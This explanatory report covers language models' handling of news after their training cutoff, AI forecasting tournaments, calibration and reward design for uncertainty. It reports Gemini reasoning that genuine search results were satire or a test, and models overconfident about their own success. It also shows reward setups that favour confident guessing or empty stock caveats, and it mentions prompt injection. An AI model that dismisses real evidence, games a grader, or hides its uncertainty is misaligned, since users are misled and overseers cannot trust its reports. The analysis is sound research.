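| One day | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| One month | 0.25% | 20% |
| One year | 3% | 76% |
| Two years | 5.9% | 86% |

As the period about which the model has no news grows, the same report, judged with the same knowledge of the world, goes from almost certainly false to probably true. With these numbers, the probability passes 50 percent after about four months. The whole period counts, even if the event itself is only hours old, as in Maduro's case.

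If a model assumes that no time has passed since its cutoff, it assigns zero probability to any later event having happened, and no evidence can raise that probability. It must then explain any news article about such an event in some other way, for instance as a hoax, fiction, or a test of the model.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a post from early 2026, describes reasoning of this kind in Gemini 3.0 Pro, even though the model had a search tool. When the model was asked who leads the Department of War, its search results had dates in 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. In its written reasoning, it took this as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". In another conversation, it treated the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that it was being tested. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so a user who didn't open the reasoning would rarely have noticed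 the problem.

A model that is only unsure of the date should revise its estimate fairly quickly. Suppose it starts with a 90 percent chance that no time has passed since its cutoff and a 10 percent chance that a year has. With the same numbers as before, one report of a surprising event raises the chance that a year has passed from 10 to 31 percent, and a second report, of an unrelated event, raises it to 64 percent. A page of search results full of unfamiliar news should therefore bring it close to 100 percent.

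This only works if the reports are independent. A novelist or a tester can invent a whole year of news at once, so the single assumption "this is a test" explains ten strange headlines as easily as one. That may be why Gemini kept returning to that assumption. A commenter on the post suggested another cause, that Google had trained the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker uses hidden text to take over a model, often by misdescribing the model's situation. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

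### When doubt is right

The factor of 100 in the calculation is an assumption, and for some claims it is far too high. If a report is only ten times as likely when the event is real as when it is not, the event's probability after a year is 24 percent, and the model should lean towards disbelief.

A model may reject true news that resembles false claims in its training text. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and gave his inauguration date. Willison explains that without this line the model would have denied that he was president, because of its cutoff and because its training text covered Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. In that text, claims that Trump had won an election after 2016 were often false, so another such claim was weak evidence.

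Users also misremember real events and ask about details that never happened. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on such questions, each written by slightly altering a fact from a real news story. Models that scored 88 to 96 percent on accurate questions scored 19 to 70 percent on the altered ones. The most easily misled model based its answer on the invented fact 64 percent of the time. Simply training models to believe users would make this error more common.

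True and false claims about Maduro's capture circulated on the day it happened. The White House had confirmed the capture, but EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that some widely shared pictures of him in custody came from Google's AI tools. An assistant could reasonably have doubted those pictures.

But reasonable doubt rarely justifies saying "That didn't happen". A model that flatly denies reports it gives a 24 percent chance will be wrong about one time in four. Since it has no record of the period, it can say instead that the claim is surprising and that it can't check it.

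### Supplying the date and the news

The date in a system prompt gives the model the number that the calculation above depends on most. It doesn't provide any information about events after the cutoff, and the model can still fail to use the date correctly. AI Overview stated the correct year but then got the next year wrong, and Gemini mistook the correct date for part of a test.

Web search gives a model news from after its cutoff. In 2026, Suzgun and colleagues ran the largest test of this. For 14 days in February, they had a language model write multiple-choice questions about each day's stories from six regional services of BBC News, and they put the 2,100 questions to six chatbots. Each question stated the date. The four best chatbots got more than 90 percent right, and Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 percent. When the researchers turned search off, accuracy fell from between 89 and 97 percent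 to between 51 and 61 percent. Guessing would get 20 percent, so even without search the models could work out some answers from the date, the options and their older knowledge.

Most of the remaining mistakes came from the search. Of 1,497 errors, 71.5 percent happened because the chatbot found nothing useful or found a source with different details. In Hindi, accuracy was only 79 percent, partly because the chatbots often relied on English pages. A BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the chatbots answered 10 to 12 percent, the figure in the English sources.

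Errors that resemble the Maduro denial were much rarer. In 123 cases, the model overrode the evidence it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs, and in another 27 it confused time periods or gave outdated information. Together these are about 1.2 percent of all 12,600 answers. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often the model would deny that an event happened, because a typical question asked for a detail, such as the city hosting a round of peace talks, and so implied that the event was real. The error counts are also uncertain, because three language models sorted the errors into types and agreed unanimously on only 54.5 percent of them.

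Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell that an event is real when given the right evidence, in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected 3,995 true claims from Wikipedia's pages on current events in 2024 and 2025, all from after the cutoffs of the seven models they tested. They kept only claims that the models had judged false without evidence, then supplied the sources that Wikipedia cites.

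In a separate experiment with older claims from fact-checking websites, the models received false evidence against their correct answers. The last column below covers answers that a model had given consistently in repeated runs.

| Model | Still rejected true news, given correct evidence | Gave up a correct answer, given false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 49% |
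| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 51% |

The last column suggests that Llama 3 8B accepts most claims whether or not they are true, which may explain its excellent score in the middle column. Every recent claim in the test was true, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored perfectly. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral 7B were better than the rest at keeping their correct answers, but they also rejected much more true news than Llama did. The trade-off isn't strict, as Phi-4 did badly on both measures.

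The middle column exaggerates how often these models would reject news in ordinary use, because it includes only claims they had already got wrong. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. Still, the results show that a model can reject correct evidence in its prompt.

A product also has to search for the news before its model can use it. Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, still got the Maduro story wrong hours after the announcement.

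### Instructions for claims that a model can't check

Anthropic has revised its instructions to Claude about events after its training cutoff several times. In late 2024, it told Claude never to call such events "unverified, rumors, alleged, or inaccurate", according to PromptLayer's *What We Can Learn from Anthropic's System Prompt Updates*. A model could still express the same disbelief in other words. By Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic was telling the model to search automatically when a user asked about current news.

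Anthropic wrote a more general rule for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Unless the model can search, it should avoid "agreeing with or denying" claims about events after its cutoff. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) keeps this rule and adds that the model should answer as a highly informed person in May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. For questions such as who holds an office, the model should give its latest information with a warning that it may be out of date, and point to web search.

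The comparison with a person from May 2026 is well chosen because it gives the model its cutoff and the present date, and so the time between them. Such a person would expect to have missed some news and wouldn't assume that an unfamiliar event was a hoax. They would also find some claims far more believable than others. But a model that followed the rule against confirming or denying literally would treat a report that a central bank has cut interest rates the same way as a report that Australia has moved its capital to Perth.

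Anthropic states the facts about a few events in the prompt, as it did with Trump's presidency and the suspension of Fable 5. This works only for events that someone at the company thought to include. Training on later text removes the need for such notes. Anthropic dropped the line about Trump for Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, but that model's training doesn't cover events after January.

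Anthropic publishes one version of each current prompt, used in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions used with search on, so outsiders can't tell from the published text how Anthropic wants Claude to weigh a surprising search result against what it already knows.

How well an instruction works also depends on the model. In the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B followed the instruction to admit ignorance on only 13 percent of questions from after its measured cutoff, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 99 percent. But the same Gemini model rejected 74 percent of the true claims in Sun and colleagues' test, where it had just read the evidence and had to give a verdict.

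## How well can models forecast when asked for a probability?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Their builders give a language model the date, let it search the news, and usually combine several forecasts into one. It is much less clear how well a model forecasts without that help, or over several years.

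### Building a fair test

A fair test has to use events that the model can't remember. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work, and choosing events after its stated cutoff helps only if that date is right. Search results can also reveal the answer. Someone who tests a model in June on a March election has to block every article written after the vote and every older page updated since. The choice of questions can leak information too, because a person writing them in June knows which events turned out to matter.

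The cleanest solution is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait. Metaculus does this in its tournaments for AI forecasting bots. From January to April 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of the site's best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

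The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period, but the news available to them was at least as recent. A Pro who forecast early and didn't return to update the forecast may have missed later news.

To choose a bot team, Metaculus took the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did *not* answer. Choosing them by the shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on exactly those questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, and the bot team's score was

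100 × ln(*p*_bots / *p*_Pros),

where *p* is the probability a team gave to the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave it 60 percent and the bots 54 percent, the bots scored about −10.5.

### From a clear human lead to a near tie

The summer results in the table are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column converts the average score into how much less probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome than the Pros did.

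| Season | Bot team's average score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be noise, but 99 questions are not enough to measure the gap that remains. The 95 percent confidence interval for spring runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could be slightly better. A single surprising event can decide the result. For example, if the bots give an event 1 percent, the Pros give it 10 percent, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points on that question. Averaged over the 99 questions, that is 2.3 points, nearly twice the spring gap.

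The Pros did better on 64 percent of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they often won by a larger margin. Individual Pros also ranked above most individual bots. They took nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking in spring and six in summer.

### The ForecastBench comparison

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In its first results, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on 200 questions (*ForecastBench*, 2024). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

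Half of the comparison rests on "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half uses "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. As Epoch AI explains, the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty and reports them on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. If *B* is the adjusted Brier score, the index is

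100 × (1 − √*B*).

Higher is better on this index, the opposite of the Brier score. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and about 0.059 for the best AI system on market questions in April 2026. These convert to about 80 and 76 on the index. In early July, the AI company Lightning Rod reported overall index scores of 69.3 for superforecasters and 67.7 for its own model, Foresight-v3, which was then in fourth place. If each overall score came from a single Brier score, the Brier scores would be about 0.094 and 0.104. The April and July figures cover different sets of questions, so they don't show a trend.

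Later in July, a system from the company Cassi AI led the AI entrants. A test of whether it was less accurate than superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is no evidence of a difference. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, and these entries could still be somewhat worse than superforecasters without the test detecting it. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first named system to do so. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill, because looking up data and calculating historical rates helps less with one-off events. But a system with search might find a market's current price and repeat it, which would earn a good score with little forecasting.

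Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The systems now answer different questions than the people did, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned to collect new human forecasts in fall 2026.

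Luck is another problem when many systems enter. A participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that, with enough attempts, one will beat the human benchmark by chance. Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the human forecasters, and each has a 10 percent chance of ranking above them by luck. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The real figure would be lower because the systems answer many of the same questions. A single system in first place is therefore weak evidence that models forecast better than people, but this kind of luck doesn't explain why the whole group moved up, with 17 entries above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking that uses only dataset questions.

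### The first AI winner of a Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a cruise ship's passengers. In the spring Cup, people took the top two places, ahead of a system from the company Preseen.

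The Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters. It also has only about fifty questions, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck can greatly affect how its hundreds of entrants rank. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares recent tournament successes to exhibition results. The tournament between Pros and bots is better evidence, and the Pros still had a tiny lead there in summer.

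### What the systems add to a language model

The 65 simple bots that Metaculus ran itself give some idea of what a model can do with little help. They used different language models but the same short prompt. Each searched the news, made five forecasts and combined them. The prompt included the current date and questions about how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about. The best bot used GPT-5.1 and finished 18th of 173.

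The leading systems do more at each step. Cassi's system generates smaller questions and search queries, filters the results for relevance and date, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, also runs several research tools in parallel and combines multiple runs. The general models behind ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, another post on Alexander's blog.

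Combining forecasts helps for a mathematical reason. For *n* forecasts *pᵢ* with average *p̄*, and an outcome *o* of 0 or 1,

(*p̄* − *o*)² = average of (*pᵢ* − *o*)² − average of (*pᵢ* − *p̄*)².

The squared error of the average forecast is therefore never higher than the average squared error, and it is lower whenever the forecasts differ. Five runs that give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 to an event that happens have an average squared error of 0.11. Their average, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.09. But the average can still be worse than the best forecaster's result, and adding bad forecasters raises the first term of the formula. This fits the summer results, where a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros while the top ten scored −0.26.

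How much search contributes is less clear. Metaculus ran eleven bots on an older model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups, including one bot with no research. The bot with the standard news service scored higher than the one without research, but their confidence intervals overlapped. Extra reasoning helped more consistently. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the one that reasoned more did better.

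Expensive additions may not matter much. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Cup, told reporters that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million in total.

### Training a model on outcomes

Developers can also train the language model itself to forecast, using events whose outcomes are now known:

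1. Collect questions that were resolved after the model's training text ended, and record the outcomes.
2. Save news for each question from before the date of the forecast, and give the model nothing later.
3. Have the model write several answers to each question, each with its reasoning and a probability.
4. Give each answer a reward based on its probability and the outcome.
5. Adjust the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely.
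6. Test the model on questions that were resolved later than any used in training.

The last step needs later questions because the rewards contain information about the outcomes. A model rewarded for assigning a high probability to a candidate's victory may learn that the candidate won, as well as how to forecast elections.

The choice of reward determines whether honest probabilities pay. Suppose the reward is the negative squared error, −(*p* − *o*)², and the event's real chance is *q*. The expected reward is

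−*q*(1 − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)*p*² = −(*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*).

The model can't change the second term, so it does best by stating *p* = *q*. A similar reward, 1 minus the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, has an expected value of (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*. If *q* is 0.7, this rises until *p* reaches 1, so training would push the model to call a 70 percent chance a certainty.

Even the right reward can favor an inaccurate probability on a single question. Suppose three answers give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event with a 70 percent chance. If the event happens, the overconfident answer of 0.9 earns the highest reward. Averaged over many such events, the rewards are −0.22, −0.21 and −0.25, so 0.7 earns the most. These differences are small compared with how much the reward varies by chance on any one question, so this kind of training needs many questions.

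Systems that include specially trained models do well in current tests, but the effect of the training is hard to separate from that of the system's other parts. Three entries from the company Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary ranking in July. Torchcast says it combines models it trained itself with commercial ones and a set of programs for research and analysis. Other startups use past outcomes to improve their systems without changing a model's weights. They give their systems snapshots of old data, rerun past questions with different instructions or sources, and keep the changes that would have improved the forecasts.

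### Calibration is a separate skill

Two systems can have the same Brier score for different reasons. One may separate likely events from unlikely ones well but state exaggerated probabilities, while the other states sound probabilities but separates events less well. The first is easier to fix. If events to which a system gives 90 percent happen 75 percent of the time, its overconfidence adds (0.90 − 0.75)² = 0.0225 to its Brier score on those questions. A developer who has seen this pattern on enough earlier questions can correct it by changing the odds:

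new odds = (old odds)^*a*.

A 90 percent chance means odds of 9 to 1. With *a* = ½, the new odds are 3 to 1, or 75 percent. This makes the stated probabilities more useful but doesn't improve the system's ranking of events.

An exponent above 1 makes forecasts more extreme, which is sometimes the right correction to a group's average. If five forecasters each hold a different piece of evidence for the same conclusion, the average of their probabilities is not extreme enough, because none of them has seen all five pieces. But five runs of one model on the same articles share most of their evidence, so the same correction could make the forecast overconfident. In a Metaculus survey after the spring tournament, bot makers recommended measures against overconfidence but disagreed about adjusting probabilities afterwards.

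Published tests give little direct evidence of how well calibrated the leading systems are. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that forecasting systems are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, but gives no rate. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) measured confidence in 16 models and found poor calibration, but the models were small and old, ranging from GPT-2 to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The paper also took its confidence figures from the probabilities of the models' output tokens rather than asking the models to state a probability.

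The measure itself is also odd. For yes-or-no questions, Yuan and colleagues compared a model's confidence with a target derived from the probability *P* that the Metaculus crowd had given to the correct outcome:

target = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)), where *x* = ln(*P* / 0.5) / ln 2.

If the crowd was certain and right, *P* and *x* are both 1, but the target is only 0.73. A model that was also certain and right would receive a penalty of (1 − 0.73)², or about 0.07. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether events happen as often as a model's probabilities imply.

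### Forecasting its own success

A model's forecasts about its own work are much easier to check, because the outcome is known within minutes. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve. Most were still better than chance at predicting which ones, meaning that for a random pair of one solved and one failed task, the model was more likely than not to have given the solved task the higher probability.

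Larger and newer models were generally no better at this. Claude models were an exception, each less overconfident than the one before. The researchers turned off reasoning before the answer in this experiment, because otherwise a model could solve a task first and then report how it had gone.

A second experiment gave the estimates consequences. The researchers offered models nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. With a probability *p* of success, the expected profit is

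*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1,

so a model that simply wants the most money should accept when *p* is above one half. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per job offered.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only about half the jobs by the fifth offer and made money, mostly because it had become more cautious. Its calibration improved only slightly, and it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. In general, the models chose reasonably given their estimates, but those estimates were too high.

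Working through a task did not reliably improve the models' estimates either. In longer programming tasks that allowed up to 70 tool uses, the models estimated their chance of success again after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at predicting success after finishing than at the first step. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the error may have changed since.

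### Long horizons, conditions and rare events

All the tournaments described here cover weeks or months. The Metaculus Cup runs for about four months, and systems enter ForecastBench's main ranking 50 days after submitting their forecasts. People forecast much less reliably when events are further away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the startup Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

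Tournament questions also need a definite answer by a certain date, which excludes much of what people want to know. For example, a government may want to know how the crime rate would differ with and without a policy. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts who spoke to the blog expected gradual improvement, but thought models were still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

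Forecasts of rare disasters are the hardest to test. Suppose an event has a 0.1 percent chance and a system gives it 1 percent. The forecast is ten times too high, which would matter greatly to an insurer, but it raises the expected Brier score by only 0.009², or about 0.00008. The gap between the best AI system and superforecasters on market questions in April was about 250 times as large. In a set of a thousand questions about such events, only one event would happen on average.

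## What does training a model to admit uncertainty reward?

A model that can estimate the chance of an event may still reply that nobody can know the future. Its reply depends largely on what its developer rewarded in post-training. Developers say they want calibrated statements, but a grader can check for cautious wording immediately and must wait for the outcome to check a forecast's accuracy.

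### What developers ask for

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI intended the first draft, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), to guide researchers and the people who label training data. The February 2025 version had a default called "Express uncertainty", according to thezvi's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The April version (OpenAI, 2025) listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from a model's mistakes.

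An example in the version of 27 October 2025 shows that a caveat alone isn't enough. OpenAI (2025) imagines a user who asks whether to buy shares in a company called Acme. The bad answer consists of a disclaimer about not being a licensed adviser and a remark that investing depends on one's goals, timeline and tolerance for risk. The good answer also includes a disclaimer, along with the view that broad index funds suit most people better and an offer to set out the case for and against Acme.

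A medical example shows the opposite mistake. A user gets dizzy on standing up, and the bad answer flatly diagnoses orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure. The good answer gives the same condition as the typical cause, mentions that there are others, and explains when to see a doctor, which is close to what a good forecaster does. The good answer about Acme is more cautious, since it gives no view on how likely the shares are to rise. Both examples follow a rule that the model should leave definitive advice to licensed professionals.

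Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets a more general standard. Claude should be "calibrated" and should not convey beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". Both understating and overstating a well-founded estimate therefore break the rule. Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers "epistemic cowardice" when they serve to avoid controversy or placate people. It also counts needless caveats and wishy-washy answers as failures.

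According to the constitution, someone with a serious diagnosis may not want to hear a prediction of how likely a treatment is to work, so Claude may first have to find out gently what the person wants to know. Claude would hold back because of the patient's wishes, so a patient who asks for the odds should presumably get them.

In these passages, both companies want caution to come with useful content. Anthropic also warns that training Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that doesn't serve the user, might teach it the broader lesson that covering itself matters more than helping. Training it to repeat a standard warning about the future could have the same effect.

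### Learning "I don't know" from examples

The most direct way to teach a model to admit ignorance is to give it examples to imitate:

1. Ask the model many questions with known answers, several times each.
2. Mark the questions that it usually gets wrong.
3. Make "I don't know" the example answer to those questions, and keep the correct answer for the others.
4. Fine-tune the model on these examples.

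Training models to admit uncertainty is not a new goal. The *'GPT calibration' tag*, a reading list on the writer Gwern's website, includes a 2020 paper on reducing overconfidence in conversational agents and the 2023 paper *R-Tuning: Teaching Large Language Models to Refuse Unknown Questions*.

Fine-tuning rewards a model for matching how often each kind of answer appears in the examples. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and let *a* be the share of them whose example answer is "I don't know". If the model gives that answer with probability *p*, its average loss on the choice is

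−*a* log *p* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *p* = *a*. The result therefore depends on what the model can tell apart. If its activations differ between facts it has learned and facts it hasn't, it can learn to decline when it really doesn't know. But if a date in the question predicts the example answer almost as well, it may learn to react to the date.

If the answer to 95 percent of the training questions that mention 2027 or later is "I don't know," a model that relies only on the year will decline such questions 95 percent of the time. It will usually decline even to say whether the solar eclipse of August 2027 will take place, although astronomers can predict it with near certainty.

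Open questions about the future are especially likely to produce this problem, because step 2 doesn't work when nobody yet knows which answers are wrong. A developer who wants to train on such questions has to choose the example answers in some other way, and the easiest is to give every question the same cautious reply.

### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models push in the other direction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. If a model's answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

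*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*.

"I don't know" scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever *q*, the chance of being right, is above zero. This is true even of a stranger's birthday, which a random guess gets right about one time in 365. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

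Suppose model A knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and declines the other 40. Model B knows the same 60 but guesses on the rest and gets 4 right. B scores 64 points and A scores 60, although B has made 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Judging by the grading instructions, admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing invented details.

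Their remedy is to put a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2. With a penalty of 3, model A still has 60 points, and model B falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

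When the instructions state the confidence target, one model can score best at every target by answering whenever its confidence exceeds the target and abstaining otherwise. A hidden penalty for mistakes instead favors models that guess more if it is low and models that abstain more if it is high. Researchers can test whether a model follows the stated target by asking it the same questions with several targets and checking whether its mistakes become rarer as the target rises.

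The rule also works for facts that may have changed since a model's cutoff. If a model assigns a probability of 0.85 that the minister named in its training data is still in office, it should name her when the target is 0.75 and decline to answer when the target is 0.9.

It works less well for open questions. A model that gives an event an 80 percent chance would have to answer "yes" under the lower target and "I don't know" under the higher one, and the user would not learn the 80 percent from either answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories. They set aside stated probabilities, which they say can be useful but can also sound unnatural.

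The derivations are hard to dispute, but it is less certain how strongly benchmarks shape what developers reward. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models stay in "test-taking" mode because developers optimise for leaderboards. They did not train two copies of a model, one under each scoring rule, to measure the difference.

### Rewarding honest confidence

In a sense, pre-training already rewards honest probabilities, because its average penalty, the negative log probability of the actual next token, is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning. They add that models may lose this calibration once post-training rewards something else.

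A calibrated base model still makes things up. Kalai and colleagues prove that for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, its error rate will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. News from the last weeks before a cutoff may be especially prone to these errors because the training text rarely repeats it. But much news follows patterns, and the theorem doesn't cover facts that do.

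Post-training can reward honest confidence too, by having the model state a probability *p* that its answer is right. Kalai and colleagues cite *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues, among proposals for expressing degrees of uncertainty. A simple reward of this general type gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

reward = *c* − (*p* − *c*)²,

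where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the real chance of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

*q*² − (*p* − *q*)².

As with the squared-error reward for forecasts, a model gets the highest expected reward by stating its confidence honestly. If it has a 50 percent chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.25 when it states 50 percent confidence and zero when it states 100 percent. The first term grows with *q*, so the model also has a reason to find the answer most likely to be right.

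A model can exploit this reward by making vaguer statements, which raises *q*. "Sometime in autumn" is more likely to be right than "30 September", and "the situation may change" is almost never wrong. Unless the grader requires a certain level of detail, a confident statement with hardly any content earns the highest reward. Forecasting questions prevent this by fixing the event and the deadline in advance, which is one reason developers can train forecasters on events whose outcomes they know.

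### Graders without an answer key

Most questions that people put to an assistant have no answer key, so developers have people or other models judge the answers. In a common version, graders pick the better of two answers, and a separate model learns to give each answer a reward *r* that predicts their choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

Suppose that, when two answers are otherwise equally good, graders choose the one with a caveat 60 percent of the time. The formula gives the caveat a value of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reward model doesn't learn when caveats help, it will add this amount to the score of every answer with a caveat. Graders could have the opposite preference, as the WildBench instructions show. The same formula would then give caveats a negative value, and a model would learn to leave out caveats that users need.

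A grader that follows written norms should do better. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against its Model Spec, using 596 prompts that cover 225 requirements. GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply from 1 to 7 based on the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric describing what counts as compliance for that prompt. The researchers take the median of five scores and count a 6 or 7 as compliant.

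By this measure, GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. These are overall rates, so they don't show whether the models express uncertainty well. The 596 prompts cover 225 requirements, an average of fewer than three each. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view and say some improvement was to be expected because the Spec has changed since OpenAI trained the older models.

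The test measures finished models, but a developer could use the same kind of grader to supply rewards during training. Whether that training rewarded judgement would depend on the rubric. An empty warning would fail a rubric that requires "an estimate, with the main reasons for doubt", but it would pass one that requires the reply to "acknowledge uncertainty". Taking the median of five scores wouldn't help, since all five would be based on the same rubric.

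### How a caveat becomes a stock phrase

Suppose half of 100 questions about the future concern events with a true probability of 0.9, and the other half concern events with a true probability of 0.2. A forecaster who states these probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the first half and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on the second, for an average of 0.125. One who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

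Now suppose that the grader only checks whether an answer contains a caveat.

| Answer to each question | Expected Brier score | Marks from the caveat check |
|---|---|---|
| True probability, with a caveat | 0.125 | 100 |
| True probability, without a caveat | 0.125 | 0 |
| Flat "yes" or "no", whichever is likelier | 0.15 | 0 |
| "50 percent", with a caveat | 0.25 | 100 |
| "The future is uncertain", with no number | 0.25 if scored as 0.5 | 100 |

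The grader can't distinguish the best forecaster from the two worst. It even scores a constant 50 percent higher than flat answers of "yes" and "no", although the flat answers have a much better Brier score. Flat answers are flawed because they hide the risk of being wrong, but unlike the constant 50 percent, they separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

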